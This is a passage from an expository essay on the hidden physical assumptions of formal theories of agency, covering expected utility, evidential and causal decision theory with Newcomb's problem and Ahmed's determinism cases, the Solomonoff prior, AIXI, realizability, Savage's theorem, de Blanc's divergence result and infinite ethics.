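# Assumptions about the physical world in formal theories of agency

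## Four theories of agency and how each can depend on the world

A formal theory of agency is a mathematical account of how an agent ought to form beliefs and choose what to do. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program, and its environment is everything it interacts with. Expected utility theory deals with choice under uncertainty, and evidential and causal decision theory are rival versions of it. Solomonoff induction deals with prediction. AIXI combines prediction and choice in an idealized agent, which some AI researchers treat as the upper limit of machine intelligence.

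Each of these theories assumes something about the physical world, for instance that a computer program could reproduce it or that the agent is separate from it, although authors often present them as theories of any rational agent in any world. How much an assumption matters depends on how the theory uses it, and judging that requires the theory's definitions.

### Expected utility

An agent with a choice to make has several acts available and does not know which of several possible states the world is in. Each act, combined with each state, produces an outcome, and the agent attaches a number to that outcome, its utility. The expected utility of an act a is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

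EU(a) = Σₛ P(s if a) × u(a, s)

Here s runs over the possible states, and the rational act is the one with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the formula with a student who argues that studying for an exam is pointless because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks the effect of studying on his chance of passing. Suppose that a pass is worth 10, the effort of studying subtracts 1, and studying raises the chance of a pass from 40 to 80 per cent. Then studying scores 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, and not studying scores 0.4 × 10 = 4.

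### Evidential and causal decision theory

The formula leaves one thing open, the meaning of "P(s if a)". In evidential decision theory (EDT) it is the ordinary conditional probability P(s ∣ a), that is, P(s and a) divided by P(a). EDT therefore ranks each act by how good the world would be given the news that the act is done. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks each act by what it would bring about. If s describes only things that the act cannot influence, its probability stays at P(s) whatever the agent does:

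EDT: V(a) = Σₛ P(s ∣ a) × u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s)

Philosophers have written CDT in several ways. In David Lewis's 1981 version, each state s is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does now. This version keeps the formula above and puts all the causal information in the states.

For the student, the two rules recommend the same choice, because studying is both a cause of passing and evidence of it. They recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box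 empty if it expected the agent to take both.

| What the predictor expected | Payoff from the opaque box alone | Payoff from both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time whichever choice the agent makes, and utility equals the money received. Let c be the agent's probability that the million is in the box.

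| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | c × $1,000,000 |
| Value of two boxes | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 | c × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Higher-ranked act | One box | Two boxes |

In the CDT column, taking two boxes yields exactly $1,000 more than taking one for every value of c. This is the student's argument again, except that now the act really cannot change the state. In the EDT column the gap is large, and with these payoffs taking one box does better whenever the predictor is more than 50.05 per cent accurate. Because such low accuracy is enough, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that problems with the same structure are fairly common. Employers try to predict whether an employee will prove trustworthy, and a predictor with access to an AI system's source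 code could do much better than an employer.

The rational choice is still disputed. People who take one box end up richer, but defenders of CDT answer that the problem rewards irrationality. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4 per cent of 931 respondents favoured two boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured one. Everitt and colleagues also describe a case in which EDT looks like the worse rule. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but it is evidence of one, so EDT ranks petting below not petting. CDT ranks petting first, as most people would expect a sensible rule to do.

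### The Solomonoff prior

Neither rule supplies the probabilities. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a starting point for any prediction problem whatever. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and feed it a program made of coin flips. The Solomonoff prior gives a string of data x the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p))

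The sum runs over the programs p that make the machine print x followed by anything, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Only the bits the machine needs to print x count, so padding a program does not add to the total. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024, and a particular 20-bit program with probability about one in a million. Short programs therefore contribute most of the sum. After the data 1, 4, 9, 16, a program that prints the square numbers is short, while one that prints these four numbers and then 17 needs extra bits for the exception. The predicted probability of a next symbol is the probability of the data with that symbol added, divided by the probability of the data so far.

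*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives a second description of the same distribution, equal to the first up to a constant factor. In this description, M is a weighted average of the predictions of every computable hypothesis (strictly, of a slightly larger class), including random processes such as tosses of a biased coin. A hypothesis whose shortest description takes K bits gets the weight 2^(−K). No program can compute M exactly, but programs can approximate it from below.

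### AIXI

Prediction alone does not involve action. Marcus Hutter's AIXI adds it by means of a loop. In each cycle the agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Then the next cycle begins, up to some final cycle m. A policy π is a rule that picks each action from everything that has happened so far, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest value of

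V(π) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p)) × R(π, p)

Each p is now a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards, so it represents one possible environment. R(π, p) is the total reward that π would collect in it. The formula is expected utility again, with environments as the states, reward as the utility and program length as the source of the probabilities. Over time, AIXI drops every program whose output would have differed from what it actually received, and it plans with the rest. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a longer form of the rule that shows the planning explicitly, alternating between maximizing over the next action and averaging over the next observation and reward, through cycle m.

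AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

According to Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), AIXI assumes only that the environment comes from a computable probability distribution. But the interaction loop also assumes that the environment program p has no access to the agent except through the actions it receives. The computability assumption restricts which environments are included in AIXI's sum, while the separation of agent and environment is built into the notation used to write all of them.

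### Three ways to assume something about the world

Sometimes a formalism cannot express the alternative. Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory starts from a function that assigns a probability distribution Pₐ over outcomes to each act a. It is usually clear what Pₐ should be for a game of chess or a bet on a horse. Everitt and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem cannot be properly formalized this way, because nothing in Savage's framework determines Pₐ when the contents of a box depend on a forecast of the act. One can apply the framework by inserting either the evidential or the causal probabilities, but that means choosing between EDT and CDT without guidance from the framework.

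A theorem may need the assumption as a premise even though the definitions make sense without it. A classic theorem guarantees that a Bayesian agent's predictions approach the true probabilities if the agent's mixture of hypotheses gives the true environment some weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes how AIXI fails to meet this condition in a world that contains a second AIXI. Every environment in AIXI's mixture is computable in the relevant sense, but AIXI itself is not, so the mixture leaves out environments that contain another AIXI. The theorem then does not apply, and AIXI's predictions "do not necessarily converge" to the truth.

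The remaining possibility is that the agent can represent the alternative but gives it a prior probability of zero, or close to it. Hutter uses the old example of the ravens. Suppose that a fraction θ of an infinite population of ravens is black, and that the agent initially spreads its probability evenly over all values of θ between 0 and 1. After seeing 1,000 ravens, all black, the agent expects the next one to be black with probability 1,001/1,002. But it still gives probability zero to the hypothesis that all ravens are black, θ = 1. That hypothesis is a single point in a continuous range, so it started with probability zero, and no number of black ravens will change that.

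### Realizability

The reason lies in Bayes's rule, by which an agent revises its probability for a hypothesis h on seeing evidence e:

P(h ∣ e) = P(e ∣ h) × P(h) / P(e)

If P(h) = 0, then P(h ∣ e) = P(e ∣ h) × 0 / P(e) = 0.

The result becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence, so the probability stays at zero for good. (If P(e) is itself zero the rule is undefined, which is no help to h either.)

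This is why many theorems about learning assume realizability, meaning that the agent gives positive probability to the true environment. Game theorists call the same condition a "grain of truth". Demski and Garrabrant observe that it is often just a technical convenience for a single agent in a simple world. It is much harder to satisfy when two agents are learning about each other, because giving one agent more hypotheses can change how it plays, and therefore which hypotheses the other agent needs.

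An agent can recover from a very small prior, given enough evidence, but never from a prior of zero. The Solomonoff prior gives a hypothesis with a 1,000-bit description a weight of 2^(−1000), but a thousand observations, each twice as probable on that hypothesis as on its rivals, make up the whole deficit. Hutter uses this to deal with the ravens problem, giving a positive weight to every computable value of θ, including 1. The uncomputable values still get a weight of zero, so the problem remains for them.

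### What a failed assumption shows

We can ask the same four questions about any of these assumptions. Does it enter through the formalism, the premise of a theorem or the prior? Which result fails without it? What still holds? What could replace it? The answer to the last question usually depends on the answer to the first. A theorem with a false premise may only need a different proof, but changing the prior will not help if the formalism cannot represent the situation.

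If a theorem's premise is false, its proof no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is a number that no program can compute. The hypothesis that describes this coin has no weight in the Solomonoff prior, so realizability fails. Yet Hutter proved that M predicts the tosses as well as Laplace's rule, which is simple and computable, apart from a fixed amount of total error. After h heads in n tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. The rule's total excess error grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses, so its average excess error per toss shrinks towards zero, and so does M's.

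A similar guarantee holds for Bayesian prediction in general. If a mixture gives a predictor weight w, it assigns any data at least w times the probability that the predictor does, so its total log loss exceeds the predictor's by at most log(1/w). With a weight of 1/1,024, the difference is at most 10 bits, over any length of time and in any world, computable or not. Demski and Garrabrant stress that little else is guaranteed. Without realizability, the agent's probabilities can oscillate forever between hypotheses, its estimate of an average can be arbitrarily bad, and it may fail to identify what causes what.

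The guarantee for AIXI's predictions is not known to extend to its actions, because all known optimality results for its actions assume realizability. Demski and Garrabrant answer "We don't know" to the question of whether AIXI performs well without this assumption.

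## Expected utility: available acts, independent states and finite sums

The expected utility formula needs probabilities and utilities as inputs, but the usual argument for it starts with an agent's preferences. It concludes that the agent chooses as if it had assigned probabilities and utilities and maximized expected utility. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways and that they cover a huge set of acts, including many that no physical agent could perform.

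### Deriving the numbers from preferences

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem of this kind for gambles with known probabilities. Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) gives the casino as an obvious setting. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not form a cycle. If it prefers A to B, it must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B.

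The last condition makes it possible to assign numerical utilities. If A has a utility of 1, C has a utility of 0, and the agent finds B exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of A with C otherwise, then B has a utility of 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that an agent who meets all the conditions maximizes the expected value of some utility function, and that the agent's preferences determine this function except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

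These conditions exclude outcomes of infinite value. If C were infinitely bad, the gamble would be worse than B however small the chance of C. The requirement that any two gambles be comparable is open to doubt. It holds automatically if "preference" just means what the agent chooses, since the agent has to choose something. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers and decision theorists mean a judgement about which option is better, and an agent may lack such a judgement.

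Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) dealt with cases such as horse races, where the agent isn't given the probabilities. Savage represented an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state of the world. He proved that if preferences over acts satisfy seven postulates, they determine a unique probability distribution over states and a bounded utility function over outcomes that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The agent ranks acts by their expected utility, calculated from this distribution and utility function.

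### States that the act does not influence

In Savage's theory, the probability of a state is the same whatever the agent does. The states must therefore describe matters outside the agent's control, as Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) note in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. A student deciding whether to study for an exam cannot use "pass" and "fail" as states, because studying changes their probabilities.

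He can repair this by using states that describe how the result depends on his studying. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that he would pass either way, a 40 per cent chance that he would pass only by studying, and a 20 per cent chance that he would fail either way. Studying does not change these probabilities, but it raises his chance of passing from 40 to 80 per cent. David Lewis used this device to state causal decision theory. However, it makes Savage's other demand harder to meet, because the agent must have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including one that assigns "passes after studying" to the state in which the student would fail either way.

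### Where the proof uses impossible acts

In Savage's example, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl to make an omelette, and the agent must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
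| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, trace which acts each stage of Savage's proof requires. Savage derives the probabilities first, and for this he needs only two constant acts, meaning acts that produce the same outcome in every state, one better than the other. For example, the two acts could be "$100 whatever happens" and "nothing whatever happens". If the agent would rather have $100 if event E occurs than $100 if event F occurs, it considers E more probable. To turn this ordering into numbers, Savage splits the world into smaller and smaller events, so his theorem needs infinitely many states. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) class such richness conditions as not necessary for the conclusion.

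The problem arises when Savage derives utilities, because he assumes, without listing it among his postulates, that every outcome has a constant act, which yields that outcome in every state. He can then value an outcome by finding a bet exactly as good as getting that outcome for certain. To value the six-egg omelette, the agent must consider an act that yields a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. In another of Gaifman and Liu's examples, a traveller would have to arrive by plane even though the airline has cancelled the flight.

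Imagining the act is not enough, because the agent must also rank this miracle against ordinary options precisely enough to yield a number. Gaifman and Liu also consider replacing every outcome with a sum of money, which could be paid in any state. They reject this because the attraction of Savage's theory was that it could be used to assign utilities to things other than money.

Their repair, set out in full in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (2018), keeps only the two constant acts from the first stage. Let these have utilities 1 and 0, and suppose the sixth egg is good with probability 0.8. The agent considers an act that gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and the outcome worth 0 if it is rotten. If the agent values this act as much as a 60 per cent chance of the outcome worth 1, the omelette's utility is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The method therefore doesn't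 need an act that produces a six-egg omelette even when the egg is rotten. However, the result covers only acts with finitely many possible outcomes, which Gaifman and Liu think is all that a theory of actual decisions needs.

I would not call the repair complete from a physical point of view, some of the leftover acts being odd too: 

it still lets the agent join any two acts along any event. "Fly if the flight will run, and take the train if it will not" counts as an act, although a traveller who cannot foresee the cancellation has no way of carrying it out. Herrmann and colleagues give a starker case from Savage's original theory, an act that makes a nuclear attack depend on the toss of a coin.

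### Aumann's objection and Savage's reply

Savage's method also requires an outcome to be worth the same in every state. Robert Aumann challenged this in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971, using the case of a man whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) works through several versions of the case.

Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife is equally likely to survive her operation or die, and that he would enjoy everything half as much if she died. A bet that pays $100 if she lives is worth ½ × 100 = 50 to him, and a bet that pays $100 if she dies is worth ½ × 50 = 25. He satisfies all of Savage's postulates, but Savage's method treats $100 as equally valuable in both cases, so it assigns him a probability of two-thirds that she will live. A man who really believed this, and who would enjoy money just as much if his wife died,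 would make the same choices.

In another version he violates the postulates. Suppose that x dollars are worth x to him if she lives and √x if she dies, because grief would make him cautious. He can bet on her death, which has probability ½, or on an event that has probability 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. With $100 at stake he prefers the second bet, which has an expected utility of 10 rather than 5. With $9 at stake he prefers the bet on her death, which has an expected utility of 1.5 rather than 0.9. His beliefs are the same in both cases, but someone inferring them from his bets would conclude that he thinks her death less likely than the other event when the stake is $100, and more likely when it is $9.

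Savage replied later that month. He was willing to consider the wife dying in the medical sense and yet returning to her husband in good health. He admitted that such language might seem grotesque, but he thought it useful. He called fitting a decision to his postulates an art for which he had no rules.

The reply restores outcomes with a fixed value, but does so by adding more impossible acts. Baccelli concludes that choices alone cannot identify beliefs when the value of an outcome may depend on the state. One also needs to know the agent's preferences about situations in which it could never choose.

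### Small worlds

In Savage's theory, the agent follows the proverb "look before you leap" by deciding in advance how it would respond to anything it might learn. Savage's son, in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), quotes his father's remark that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" on this principle, or to play chess. Savage therefore restricted the theory to "small worlds", where such planning is feasible, and called its use elsewhere "preposterous".

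Binmore argues that later economists forgot the restriction to small worlds. In a large world, an agent may learn something whose implications it never worked out, and may then sensibly revise its opinions in a way that Bayes's rule does not describe. AIXI plans over every computable environment, so its world is extremely large. But restricting the theory to small worlds does not remove the need for impossible acts, since the proof requires them even in the omelette example.

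### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

In the 1960s Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker avoided the impossible acts by changing the objects of preference. Their agent ranks propositions, such as "it will rain" or "I will take the train", by how welcome the news would be. It can join propositions with "and", "or" and "not", but it need not consider anything it regards as impossible. Its own acts are also propositions, so it can assign probabilities to them, which Savage's agent cannot do.

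If X and Y cannot both be true, the utility of "X or Y" is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability:

U(X or Y) = [P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Applying this to the different ways an act might turn out gives the formula of evidential decision theory. Herrmann and colleagues point out that causal theorists can also use the framework if they add causal probabilities to it.

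The price is that preferences no longer determine the probabilities. Suppose there are three possibilities, one good, one middling and one bad. Here are two different sets of beliefs and utilities:

| Proposition | First agent: probability | First agent: utility | Second agent: probability | Second agent: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Middling | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
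| Bad | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |
| Good or middling | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/5 |
| Good or bad | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Middling or bad | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −2/3 |

Both agents rank the six propositions in the same order, so we can't tell from their preferences whether the good outcome has a probability of a third or a half. Multiplying each of the first agent's probabilities by 1 + U/2 and dividing each utility by the same factor gives the second agent's probabilities and utilities. This works only while the factor is positive. If utilities were unbounded in both directions, any such factor would be negative somewhere, so the preferences would determine the probabilities. A comment on the article by Herrmann and colleagues, written by one of them, mentions unbounded utility as a way to recover unique probabilities. Another way is to ask the agent directly which of two propositions it finds more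 probable. But unbounded utility creates its own problem.

### Sums that do not converge

Suppose that an agent considers infinitely many hypotheses, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Hypothesis n has probability 2^(−n), and a certain act would pay 3^n if it were true. Each hypothesis then contributes 2^(−n) × 3^n = 1.5^n to the expected utility:

1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 + 5.0625 + …

The terms keep growing, so the sum has no finite value. If the world allows nothing beyond n = 10, the sum is about 170, and a third of it comes from the last hypothesis, whose probability is below one in a thousand. If the limit is n = 20, the sum is nearly 10,000.

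To keep the sum finite, the agent has to be certain that the real world has such a limit, because even a one-in-a-million chance that there is no limit makes the sum infinite again. If the agent accepts infinite values, the formula can fail to rank a better act higher. An act that paid 3^n + 1 would be better under every hypothesis, but its expected utility is also infinite. When some payoffs are negative, the sum can depend on the order of addition. Payoffs of (−2)^n / n contribute −1, 1/2, −1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to about −0.69 in that order and to any other number in a suitable different order.

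De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that a prior like Solomonoff's does not make large payoffs improbable enough to keep expected utility finite. His agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a computable lower limit on how small that probability can be. Its utility depends on its entire sequence of perceptions, and a program can find sequences with utility above any given number. Under these conditions, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, and it is always undefined if utility is unbounded in both directions.

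The proof relies on short programs that can print enormous numbers. The expression 9^9^9^9 takes seven characters, or 56 bits, so including it in a hypothesis lowers that hypothesis's probability by a factor of about 10^17, which is tiny compared with the number itself. In general, the largest number that a program of a given length can print grows faster than any computable function of the length, while the lower limit on the probabilities shrinks at a computable rate. For each such number, de Blanc constructs an environment that delivers at least that much utility whatever the agent does. Infinitely many of these environments each contribute at least 1 to the sum. They are all consistent with everything the agent has observed so far, so further evidence does not remove the problem.

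De Blanc lists several ways around his theorem. Utility could depend on something other than perceptions, in which case the theorem does not apply and convergence has to be checked case by case. The agent could consider fewer environments, or have an uncomputable utility function. He calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest answer, since it guarantees convergence. His earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), had shown that in a similar setting, expected utilities for a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

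In the example above, limiting utility to 1,000 reduces the sum to about 47, and a limit of a million gives about 630. The agent's choices therefore depend on the limit, and nothing in the theory determines what it should be. A limit also makes the agent very cautious once its utility is close to it. If the utility of saving n lives is n / (n + 1,000,000), an agent that has saved a billion lives has a utility of about 0.999, and saving a second billion would add only about 0.0005. The agent would refuse to save the second billion if doing so carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everyone.

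Savage's postulates imply that the agent's utility function is bounded. If utility had no upper limit, some function from states to outcomes would have infinite expected utility, and no preferences that satisfy all the postulates can accommodate such an act. Savage's theorem therefore excludes divergent sums only because it requires preferences about all functions from states to outcomes, including acts that nobody could perform. By contrast, a Jeffrey–Bolker agent that used unbounded utility to make its probabilities unique would face de Blanc's result if it also had a Solomonoff-like prior.

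Finite expected utilities do not guarantee that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step. If acting at time t is worth 1 − 1/t and never acting is worth 0, every policy has a finite value but can be improved. To exclude such cases, the paper requires utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference.

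### Infinite universes

So far the infinity has been in the agent's list of hypotheses. It can also be in the world. In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an agent that wants the world to contain as much value as possible, in a universe with infinitely many galaxies and infinitely many inhabitants. Such a universe is a serious possibility in modern cosmology. (The branches of many-worlds quantum theory are a different matter, because they have weights that add up to one.)

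If the universe contains infinitely many lives, all about equally good, their total value is infinite. It stays infinite whether someone helps one more person or harms a million. If there are infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Since a person's acts seem to affect only a finite part of the universe, no act changes the total. Bostrom calls this result "infinitarian paralysis". The problem arises even if an agent doesn't believe that the universe is infinite, because a 1 per cent chance of an infinite positive total makes the expected value of every act infinite.

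Bounded utility does not solve the problem if utility depends only on the total. An infinite total would then have a finite utility, but that utility would be the same whether or not the agent helped anyone.

In 1997 Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed comparing outcomes region by region. Roughly, one adds up the value within a finite region under each act, then expands the region. One act is better than another if its total stays ahead by at least some fixed amount once the region is large enough. An act that saves a life and changes nothing else is ahead in every region large enough to contain that life, so the method ranks it as better, as one would want.

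A drawback of this method is that its rankings depend on where people are. In an endless row of people whose lives are worth +1 and −1 alternately, the total counted from the start never rises above 1. If the same people are rearranged so that two good lives come before each bad one, which is possible because there are infinitely many of both, the total after 3,000 people is 1,000, and it grows without limit. The method ranks the second arrangement higher although nobody's life has become better or worse. It also needs a universe in which lives have locations and different ways of enlarging the region agree. Where they disagree, it may give no ranking.

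## Deterministic laws and the choice between causal and evidential theory

Causal and evidential decision theory both compare several acts, although the agent will perform only one of them. Laws of nature are deterministic if they and the complete state of the world at any one time entail its state at every other time. Such laws, together with the state of the world in the distant past, therefore entail which act the agent will perform.

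Causal decision theory tells the agent to hold fixed whatever its act cannot cause. A present act causes neither the state of the world 10,000 years ago nor the laws of nature, so it seems that the agent should hold both fixed when comparing acts. But if the laws are deterministic, holding both fixed leaves only one possible act. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), attributes this problem to the logical point that facts outside an agent's control can jointly entail a fact that seems to be within its control.

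### What would have happened otherwise

Many philosophers state CDT with counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way. The usual account of counterfactuals, from David Lewis, relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On this account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the worlds most like ours among those where A happens.

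Suppose the laws are deterministic and a woman called Suzie lowers her hand. Any possible world in which she raises it instead must differ from ours in its past or in its laws. Lewis chose a difference in laws. On his account, the most similar worlds match ours until shortly before the act, when a small miracle occurs. This is a small breach of our laws, such as one extra neuron firing in Suzie's brain. After that, our laws hold again. Lewis did not mean that Suzie can break a law, because the breach comes before her act and her act does not cause it.

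This works well for everyday purposes. If someone had pressed the button on a washing machine an hour ago, the clothes would be clean by now, whether or not a neuron had misfired at the time. Problems arise when the agent cares about the past or the laws themselves.

### A bet on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case of this kind. Suzie is certain that a particular set of deterministic laws, L, is true. Given L, some possible states of the world 10,000 years ago ("lowering pasts") entail that she will now lower her hand, and the others ("raising pasts") entail that she will raise it. She wants the world to have had a lowering past, which is worth 10 to her. She also enjoys raising her hand, which is worth 1.

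| | Lowering past | Raising past |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | 11 | 1 |
| Lower | 10 | 0 |

Let p be Suzie's probability for a lowering past. Her act cannot affect the past, so CDT uses p for both acts. Raising scores 11p + (1 − p) = 10p + 1 and lowering scores 10p, so CDT recommends raising, whatever the value of p. Yet L rules out the outcomes worth 11 and 0. Suzie is certain that if she raises her hand, the past was a raising past and she will get 1, and that if she lowers it, she will get 10. EDT therefore scores raising at 1 and lowering at 10, and recommends lowering.

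*Causal Decision Theory is false* sets out a version of Ahmed's argument in which Suzie chooses between two bets. Raising her hand wins $10 if the past determines that she lowers it, and loses $1 otherwise. Lowering her hand wins $1 if the past determines that she lowers it, and loses $10 otherwise. If p is the probability of such a past, the expected values in dollars under CDT are 11p − 1 for raising and 11p − 10 for lowering, so CDT recommends raising, by a margin of $9. But everyone who raises a hand loses $1, and everyone who lowers one wins $1. A bookmaker could take money from a follower of CDT as often as he liked. According to the paper, everyone who heard the case, in seminars and pubs, preferred lowering, including defenders of CDT.

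The wording of the bet may have influenced them. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, a later post about Ahmed's book on the subject, Schwarz points out that a bookmaker would settle the bet by watching Suzie's hand. The payoff would then depend on what she does, which she controls, so CDT would recommend lowering too. To test CDT, the payoff has to depend on the ancient state itself, as it does when Suzie wants the past to have been a certain way. Schwarz has no strong intuition about that version but leans towards raising, because it looks like Newcomb's problem with the past as the predictor.

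The payoffs have the same structure as those in Newcomb's problem, but Newcomb's problem needs an uncannily good predictor, whereas Suzie only needs to believe in deterministic laws, as many sensible people do. *Causal Decision Theory is false* also adapts the argument to laws that involve chance. Suppose some ancient state has a probability of 20 per cent if Suzie raises her hand and 80 per cent if she lowers it. Raising it wins $3 if that state obtained and loses $1 otherwise, while lowering it wins $1 if the state obtained and loses $3 otherwise. CDT recommends raising, which pays $2 more in either case, although people who raise lose 20 cents on average and people who lower gain 20 cents. This version is less persuasive because it is Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, and anyone who takes two boxes there has already accepted that kind of result.

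### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's other case is harder for a defender of CDT to accept. Suzie is 90 per cent confident of L rather than certain. Lowering her hand affirms L and raising it denies L. She gets 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. She should obviously affirm L, since that gives her a 90 per cent chance of being right.

CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals gives a different answer. Suppose that L is true and Suzie is going to affirm it. If she had denied it instead, a small miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and her denial correct. Now suppose that L is true and she is going to deny it. If she had affirmed it, L would again have been false, and she would have been wrong. If L is false, it would almost always still be false whatever she did. The table assumes that she initially thinks she is equally likely to affirm or deny L if it is true.

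| Situation | Probability | Result of affirming L | Result of denying L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she will affirm it | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| L is true and she will deny it | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| L is false | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected utility | | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Denying L scores higher by exactly the probability that L is false, however small that is. So under CDT, Suzie should bet against something she firmly believes and cannot influence, and comparing the case to Newcomb's problem does not make that more acceptable.

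One response keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary, as in the account of counterfactuals that Cian Dorr defended in 2016. On this account, if Suzie had acted differently, L would still have been true, but the arrangement of atoms in the distant past would have been very slightly different. CDT then recommends affirming L. It also recommends lowering in the bet on the past, because if Suzie had lowered her hand, the past would have been a lowering past. Ahmed objects that such a theory no longer deserves the name "causal", since Suzie's act does not cause the past to be different.

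Williamson and Sandgren (2021) raise a more damaging objection in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. In their example, a scientist who is certain of determinism has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a particular state, and must affirm or deny that the state occurred. On Dorr's account, the scientist would do no worse by denying it, for the same reason that Suzie does no worse by denying L on Lewis's account. Dorr's account therefore fails for bets about history, as Lewis's does for bets about laws.

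### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proved that the difficulty of handling both cases affects every theory with the following structure, whatever account of counterfactuals it uses. For each act, the agent supposes that it performs the act, obtains a probability distribution in which the act is certain, and calculates expected utility with that distribution. EDT uses ordinary conditional probability to obtain the distribution, and the best-known versions of CDT use various other methods.

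In both of Ahmed's cases Suzie can either raise or lower her hand, and Elga lets her have the same initial probabilities over the four combinations of past and laws. L together with a lowering past entails that she lowers her hand, so this combination has probability zero on the supposition that she raises it. Likewise, L with a raising past has probability zero on the supposition that she lowers it. Letters stand for the other probabilities, and each row adds up to 1.

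| Supposition | Lowering past, L true | Lowering past, L false | Raising past, L true | Raising past, L false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She lowers her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| She raises her hand | 0 | d | e | f |

In the bet on the laws, lowering affirms L and is correct with probability a, while raising denies L and is correct with probability d + f. To bet sensibly, Suzie needs a > d + f, and therefore a > d.

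In the bet on the past, let a lowering past be worth M and raising her hand be worth T. Lowering scores M(a + b), and raising scores Md + T. A defender of two-boxing wants raising to score higher for all positive values of M and T. This requires a + b to be no greater than d, so a cannot be greater than d, which contradicts the result for the bet on the laws.

At least one of three claims must therefore be false: that Suzie should affirm L, that she should raise her hand in the bet on the past, and that the right theory uses a single method of supposing acts. EDT implies that the second claim is false, which creates no problem for the theory. Elga finds all three claims attractive and does not choose between them.

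### Accepting the verdict or refusing to give one

The simplest reply for a causal theorist is that Suzie should raise her hand in the bet on the past. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, call people who give this reply die-hard causalists and accuse them of wishful thinking, since Suzie knows that raising could beat lowering only if the actual laws were broken. A die-hard can answer that a two-boxer facing a perfect predictor is in the same position, so the accusation counts against two-boxing as well. But die-hards still need a different answer to the bet on the laws.

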